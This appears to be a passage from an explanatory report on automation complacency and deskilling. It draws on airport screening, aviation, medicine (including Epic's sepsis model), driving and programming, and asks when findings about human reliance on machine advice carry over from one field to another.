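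In the longer sessions, the benefit of seeing a failure lasted through two hours of correct advice. A nurse might see one failure in training and then work with a faultless tool for years, which is a much harder test. Seeing a failure also lowered the students' trust in the aid, and in the longer sessions their trust never recovered to the other group's level. When a tool is nearly always right, lower trust could lead people to reject good advice.

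### False threats in airport baggage

In airport security screening, threat image projection software occasionally inserts a prerecorded image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The TSA, the American airport security agency, says on its web page *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the software daily to keep officers "focused and attentive". The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

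People who search for something they almost never find become less inclined to report it. Inserting fake threats into baggage scans gives screeners more to find, along with feedback that ordinary baggage hardly ever provides. But a screener who reports threats more readily will also stop more harmless bags, so a higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean closer attention. It is also very hard to show that the method helps screeners catch real bombs, because real bombs are so rare.

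The inserted images are useful for measuring when attention lapses. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study that used them to monitor screeners at work. When the workload was high, the detection rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. According to the newsletter, breaks can help performance recover.

Measuring one screener's detection rate reliably takes many images. If a screener who catches 80% of threats is shown 50 of them, chance alone could easily put the measured rate anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 500 threat images, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling data over many images and using a large library of representative threats.

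The images also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some look artificial. A screener could then score well by recognising fakes but still miss real threats.

### Answering before the machine

Someone who sees a machine's answer first may only check whether it looks plausible. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the questions. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion at once, while the three test designs made people give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion,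 or click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no basis for preferring answering first over waiting. As a group, they reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong.

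Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the averages suggest why. On questions where the AI was right, they imply that people were correct about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion at once, and about 67% with the three other designs. These designs therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the change in accuracy is

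19e − 5(1 − e) = 24e − 5

percentage points, which is positive only if e is above about 21%. With an AI that errs in 5% of cases, accuracy would fall by almost four points. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but any such loss matters more as the AI improves. A hospital might accept it in order to keep its doctors in practice. Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the designs preserve skill.

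Participants found the three designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), and they tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they were using a design they liked and trusted more. A hospital that let its doctors choose a design might therefore end up with the least protective one. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 60 scans would also take half an hour of a radiologist's day, though the radiologist could spend that time looking at the scans.

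The designs may help some people more than others. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the choice of replacement ingredient, the designs significantly improved results in cases where the AI was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Doctors may be more motivated than online volunteers judging pictures of food. But a doctor who answers first still has to decide how much weight to give a conflicting suggestion from the AI, and the radiologists in Agarwal's X-ray experiment did this badly.

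### Flying by hand on purpose

The American aviation regulator's 2013 safety alert encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. Its 2022 advisory circular on flight path management recommends procedures and training for hand flying, monitoring and the use of automation. Both documents are advisory. Since 2019, separate binding rules have required airline pilots to practise hand-flown departures and arrivals in a simulator, as well as flying without reliable airspeed readings.

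The alert doesn't specify how many hours or landings a pilot needs, and there is little evidence for any particular number. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the 1971 experiment on forgetting guided regulators when they set limits on inactivity. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visual conditions without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. The experiment tested people after a single gap of about four months, so it could not show whether three, six or nine months is the right limit. The limits also cover only complete breaks from flying.

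Haslbeck's comparisons of short-haul and long-haul pilots suggest that recent practice helps, but they don't show how much is enough. To investigate that, an airline could randomly assign pilots to fly an approach on raw data every two weeks, two months or six months, and later test them all in a simulator.

The kind of practice matters too. Even a raw-data landing gives a pilot little practice at navigating without the flight management computer, which the pilots in Casner's study found particularly hard.

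### What hospitals and medical schools are doing

Some hospitals have adopted rules without waiting for trials. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task unaided before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, as Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Checks before first use may prevent never-skilling, but they don't prevent deskilling, which a hospital won't detect unless it tests staff again later.

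Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests in an interview with the Association of American Medical Colleges (*Artificial intelligence in medical education*) that hospitals could turn AI tools off periodically, or program them to prompt clinicians for their opinion before giving an answer. He also says students should learn to write notes and list possible diagnoses before they get software that does these tasks for them.

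Other proposals concern training and policy. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports suggestions for checklists to evaluate AI advice, records of when the advice helped, and practice in simulations. The American Medical Association has adopted a policy to expand AI training throughout medical education (AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*). Researchers at the University of Missouri want each institution to define acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI for every task, according to ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors’ critical thinking, study finds*.

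VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?*, a Vietnamese article, discusses having doctors answer first and delaying the AI's suggestions. It reports that no clinical trial has shown that any such strategy prevents deskilling. If the fall in doctors' performance in the Polish colonoscopy study was deskilling, turning the AI tool off periodically may not be enough, because those doctors still often worked without it.

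Turning off a useful tool also deprives the patients treated that day of its benefit. Doctors could practise on recorded colonoscopies instead, at least to maintain their ability to recognise polyps.

### Letting some skills lapse

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that Chehade thinks the fear proved largely unfounded. Over the next 15 to 20 years, surgical technology improved enough that surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

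The example shows that a profession can sometimes do without a skill it once considered essential. But Chehade's account is from memory, and it covers only "many" complications, so some still need open surgery. The technology also took years to improve, and patients who had complications in the meantime needed surgeons with the old skill. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) accepts that deskilling isn't always bad, but points out that a surgical robot can fail mid-operation and that many hospitals can't afford one.

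A hospital can also preserve a skill by keeping only some of its surgeons in practice. Suppose 20 surgeons do 2,000 robotic operations a year, and one in 500 has to become an open operation. That makes four a year, so each surgeon would do one every five years, which is not often enough to stay in practice. If two surgeons handled all four, each would do two a year and could add simulator sessions. One of them would always have to be close by, so the plan suits a large hospital better than a small one.

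Letting a skill lapse is riskier when people also need it to check the machine. Wachter would no longer make students memorise the chemical reactions of the Krebs cycle or the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs. He would keep teaching diagnostic reasoning, at least for now, because he thinks professionals need to be reasonably good at a task to work well with AI on it.

Two other doctors, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because someone has to weigh a patient's circumstances and accept the risk (UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026)). Doctors would struggle to exercise that responsibility if they could no longer tell when a diagnosis was doubtful. They might not need to match the AI's accuracy, but they would need enough skill to recognise when to order another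 test or ask a colleague.

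## Which findings carry over from one field to another

Some remedies proposed for hospitals, such as simulator practice and days without the tool, resemble what airlines already do. They will help doctors only if doctors lose skill for the same reasons as pilots. Research on accuracy raises a similar problem, because many early comparisons between experts and rules tested psychologists and psychiatrists. A weather forecaster or a fire commander might have done much better against a formula.

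### Where expert intuition is reliable

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. As a young army psychologist in Israel, he felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but his assessments predicted almost nothing about how they did at the training school. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied experts whose intuition works. The fire commanders in his research usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a flaw.

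Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence in 2009, expecting to disagree, and found that they mostly agreed. They conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that particular signs reliably precede particular outcomes, and the expert must have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to the accuracy of an intuition, because people can't easily tell whether their intuitions come from skill.

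Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about specific cases, the nurses described signs missing from the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. New nurses now learn these signs in training.

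A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but practice makes them better at spotting favourable bets. Feedback can also be misleading. One early 20th-century doctor felt patients' tongues to predict who was about to develop typhoid, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease by not washing his hands between patients.

Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict rain or temperature, because similar weather patterns recur and forecasters soon find out whether they were right. They do less well with hail because it is rarer and they get less practice. Fire commanders meet the conditions in ordinary buildings, which tend to show signs of weakness before they collapse. But hardly any commander has fought a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, so the conditions aren't met there.

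Parole boards meet both conditions poorly. The recorded facts predict reoffending only weakly, and about half the men whom Burgess's score classed as likely violators did not violate parole. A board may wait years to learn how a released prisoner behaved, and it never learns how those it kept in prison would have behaved.

*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) compared professions and found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff performed poorly. The successful professions mostly judge things that don't change while being examined, whereas many of the others predict what people will do. Meehl's results about psychologists should therefore carry over more safely to parole boards and hiring than to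 grain inspection.

Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were expert at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud. A finding about one task may therefore not carry over to another, even when the same person does both.

Researchers have also held these professions to different standards. Klein's colleagues usually identified experts by asking the experts' peers, while Meehl compared experts' forecasts with a formula's. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, require experts to show superior performance that they can repeat. The studies of fire commanders did not test them against a formula, so a commander whom other firefighters admire might still do worse than one.

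Medicine does not fit the theory neatly. Kahneman and Klein describe it as a fairly regular environment, yet their list of tasks on which rules did much better than experts includes diagnosing throat infections and digestive disorders. Doctors may be expert at some diagnoses and not at others, but this idea would test the theory only if someone specified in advance which diagnoses should favour the doctor.

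A machine may do better than an expert even when the environment is regular and the expert has had good feedback. Chess is perfectly regular and its masters get years of immediate feedback, but computers have been beating the best of them since the 1990s. The two conditions help to decide whether an expert's judgement is worth having, but the only way to find out whether a rule would do better is to test it against the expert.

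Kahneman and Klein expect rules to clearly outperform human judgement when the available cues are very weak, as in parole decisions, because a rule applies them consistently. They expect the same when the environment is almost perfectly regular, because people know what to do but their attention sometimes lapses. Keeping an aircraft at its assigned altitude is an example. The pilots in Casner's study strayed from that altitude more often when flying by hand than with the autopilot on.

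### Rules in new places and later years

Rules can also fail in a new setting. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic's own tests of its sepsis model at three sites gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined tests by outside researchers, covering 922,754 patients, and found a lower average AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to how the model would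 do at the next hospital.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score partly reflected their suspicions. The same score would therefore mean something different in a hospital where doctors prescribe sooner or more often. Version 1 also used fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, while Epic trains version 2 on each hospital's past patients.

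Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. The table shows version 2's results, with the cut-off at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

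| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off score (out of 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's cut-off would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. At every site, at least 74% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. The figures also leave out the 10% to 30% of all cases in which patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

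Local training probably helped, but Epic also changed the type of model and addressed other problems with version 1, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from local training. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose a rule flags 60% of patients who will develop sepsis and 10% of those who won't. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop it, the rule produces 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 31% of the alerts are correct. If only 2% develop it, the rule produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, and the share falls to 11%.

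The same thing can happen over time in one hospital. If better hygiene cut sepsis from 7% to 2%, the rule might rank patients as well as before, but a much larger share of its alerts would be false and its predicted risks would be too high. A change in doctors' prescribing habits could also make a model that relies on antibiotic orders less accurate.

A successful rule can make itself less accurate. If staff treat flagged patients early and some of them never develop sepsis, their alerts will look false in the records. A model retrained on those records might then rate similar patients as low risk. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after version 2 was introduced, so their four sites show no sign of this effect. But the hospitals were already using version 1 alerts, which makes the effect harder to detect.

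These tests don't separate the effects of time and place. The hospitals where version 1 did badly differed from those where Epic had tested it, and most of the patients in Wong's study arrived at least five years after version 1 was released. Researchers would have to run an unchanged model at one hospital for years to measure how its performance decays over time.

Bail tools have the same limits, since a gain simulated with one model in New York is little evidence of how well the points score in Dane County works. Kahneman and Klein recommend that people monitor algorithms for changes in the environment, but acknowledge that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

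### When adding a person helps

Most studies of sepsis models test the model by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 of a standard deviation worse than whichever of them did better alone.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 of a standard deviation when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

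One of the experiments found both results with the same design. Volunteers had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. It may also matter that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems, because when the AI is much better, the person has to defer to it nearly every time to match its accuracy.

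This pattern fits several of the trials with professionals. Agarwal's radiologists and the doctors who diagnosed cases with GPT-4 both worked with an AI that was more accurate than most of them, and neither group improved significantly. As AI improves, it will be more accurate than the experts in more tasks, so a hospital that benefited from combining doctors with an older tool can't assume that the same arrangement will be best with a newer one.

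The experiments in the 2024 review appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. About 85% of the measurements came from choices between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating content such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review, yet humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone. The original finding was therefore not limited to older systems. But the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so much of the AI it covers is probably well behind current models. Also, only 54 of its experiments tested the AI alone.

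Advice about how to design these systems carries over less well. Explanations of the AI's answers made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the update, people who received them gained more from the AI. Dividing a task between the person and the AI was also associated with better results in the update, while the 2024 review included only three such experiments and found no clear answer. The update compares different experiments and tests many features at once, so these associations may not be causal, but they agree with the MASAI trial, in which an AI decided how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

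### Pilots and drivers

Studies of drivers in partly automated cars test whether people outside aviation also stop paying attention. The car controls steering and speed, and the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies of 1,482 people that compared this kind of driving with ordinary driving.

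With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, by about half a standard deviation. Some of this was useful. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, perhaps to check what the automation was doing, and in one study they spent more time on clues to what the traffic would do next. But they also glanced more at other places away from the road, by 0.40 standard deviations.

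Casner's pilots were also less attentive under automation, as their thoughts wandered more with the autopilot on than when they flew by hand. Where drivers look and what pilots think about are different measures, but both suggest that people pay less attention to a task when a machine is doing it. Because this happens to both professional pilots and ordinary drivers, it is more likely that it also happens in other fields.

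Other results carried over less well. In simulators, drivers texted and did other side tasks much more when the automation was on, a difference of 0.76 standard deviations. On real roads the difference was only 0.11 and could be due to chance. Drivers may be more careful when a crash could kill them. However, the simulator figure comes from only three groups of drivers, and this part of the research seems to overrepresent small studies with large effects.

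Mental workload was almost the same with and without the automation. Licensed nuclear crews also showed no reduction in workload, although Onnasch's meta-analysis of laboratory studies had suggested that more automation reduces it. Supervising a machine may be about as demanding as doing the task, at least when people take the supervision seriously.

Drivers have less time than pilots to recover from a lapse of attention, so the same lapse could be harmless in a cruising airliner and fatal on a motorway. Under American guidelines for in-car devices, a task is too distracting if it draws the driver's eyes off the road for more than two seconds at a time. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 60 metres in two seconds. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had 46 seconds between losing the autopilot and the start of the continuous stall warning, though they faced a much harder problem.

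Vasta and Biondi's comparison covers attention and workload, and does not test whether people become worse at driving by hand.

### Accountants and programmers

There is much less evidence on lost skill outside aviation and medicine. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, published research on accountants who forgot routine tasks while relying on their software. Lenharo notes that this software did not use AI.

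Shanteau lists accounting among the professions with real expertise. The software took away the practice that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, without making the work less regular. In this respect the accountants resembled Casner's pilots, who had to navigate without the flight management computer, a skill none of them practised. The case suggests that office workers can lose skills too, but one group of accountants can't show how common such losses are.

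In Anthropic's trial of software engineers, everyone could search the web and read instructions for the task, but those who also had an AI assistant learned less. They did especially badly on quiz questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

By contrast, the Polish doctors who trained with detection software found more adenomas than colleagues who had trained without it. A coding assistant does more of the learner's work than detection software does. It can write the program, so the learner may never work out how the program works. Detection software only marks a suspicious spot, and the trainee still moves the camera, examines the growth and decides what it is. The marks may also serve as feedback.

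This explanation predicts that trainees will learn less when a tool does more of the task. The evidence for it is weak because one study measured a single session and the other compared three doctors with three others. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning trainee programmers to either an assistant that writes code or one that only points out possible errors.

### From cockpits to clinics

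People often argue that because autopilots have eroded pilots' skills, diagnostic AI will erode doctors' skills. The table compares the two settings on six conditions that affect whether a result carries over, using colonoscopy as the clinical example.

| Condition | Why it matters | Airline cockpit | Colonoscopy with detection software |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the automation fails | People check less when they rarely see a failure | Rarely, and often with a warning | It misses some polyps, without a warning |
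| Time to respond | A sudden takeover leaves little time to understand the situation | Seconds to minutes | The doctor can slow down or look again |
| Feedback | People need it to learn and to notice a decline | Instruments show most flying errors at once | A missed adenoma may never come to light |
| Chances to practise | Unused skills fade | Few on long-haul routes, plus simulator sessions | The doctor searches the bowel in every procedure |
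| Recorded or private information | It limits what a person can add | Pilots and autopilot use many of the same measurements | Both see the same picture, but the doctor moves the camera and knows the patient |
| Who bears the blame | It affects how carefully people check and when they override | The pilots, who also share the danger | The doctor, if anyone discovers the miss |

The case for applying findings from one field to another is strongest for attention. Pilots and doctors both work with automation that is usually right. Crews on ordinary flights often skipped checks that seldom found anything, and drivers look away more when a car steers itself. Doctors probably react similarly, so a hospital should expect some of them to search less carefully once they have the software.

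The argument that findings carry over between fields is weaker for lost skill. Long-haul pilots land only a few times a month, but a doctor with detection software still guides the camera through every colonoscopy, so there is little reason to expect those hand movements to deteriorate. The skill most at risk is recognising polyps, because the software does that. We can't tell from the disputed fall in Polish doctors' unaided detection rates whether they lost that skill.

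Sudden takeovers are also much less of a problem in colonoscopy than in flying. A pilot may have to take control without warning, in an aircraft that is already off course. A doctor usually knows before the procedure whether the software is on, and nothing dangerous happens if the software stops halfway through.

Doctors get worse feedback than pilots, which makes aviation's remedies harder to copy in medicine. A pilot who practises on raw data can see the needle drift and correct the error, but a doctor who turns off the software for a day may miss adenomas without knowing it. By Kahneman and Klein's reasoning, this practice will teach the doctor little. A hospital could instead let the software run in the background and show the doctor afterwards what it found. The software's misses would still go unnoticed, and nobody seems to have tested whether this approach preserves skill.

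Blame could change behaviour in either setting. Kahneman and Klein think that personal risk may help protect some experts from overconfidence, and pilots risk their own lives. In Kentucky, judges became more lenient after a law recommended release, possibly because they could share the blame if something went wrong. If a hospital punished doctors for ignoring correct alerts but excused them for following false ones, even skilled doctors would have good reason to follow every alert.

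Other medical tools are more like an autopilot. If a surgical robot fails, the surgeon may have to operate by hand at once, with little recent practice. The surgeon will quickly see if the operation is going badly. Research on pilots is therefore a better guide to robotic surgery than to colonoscopy.
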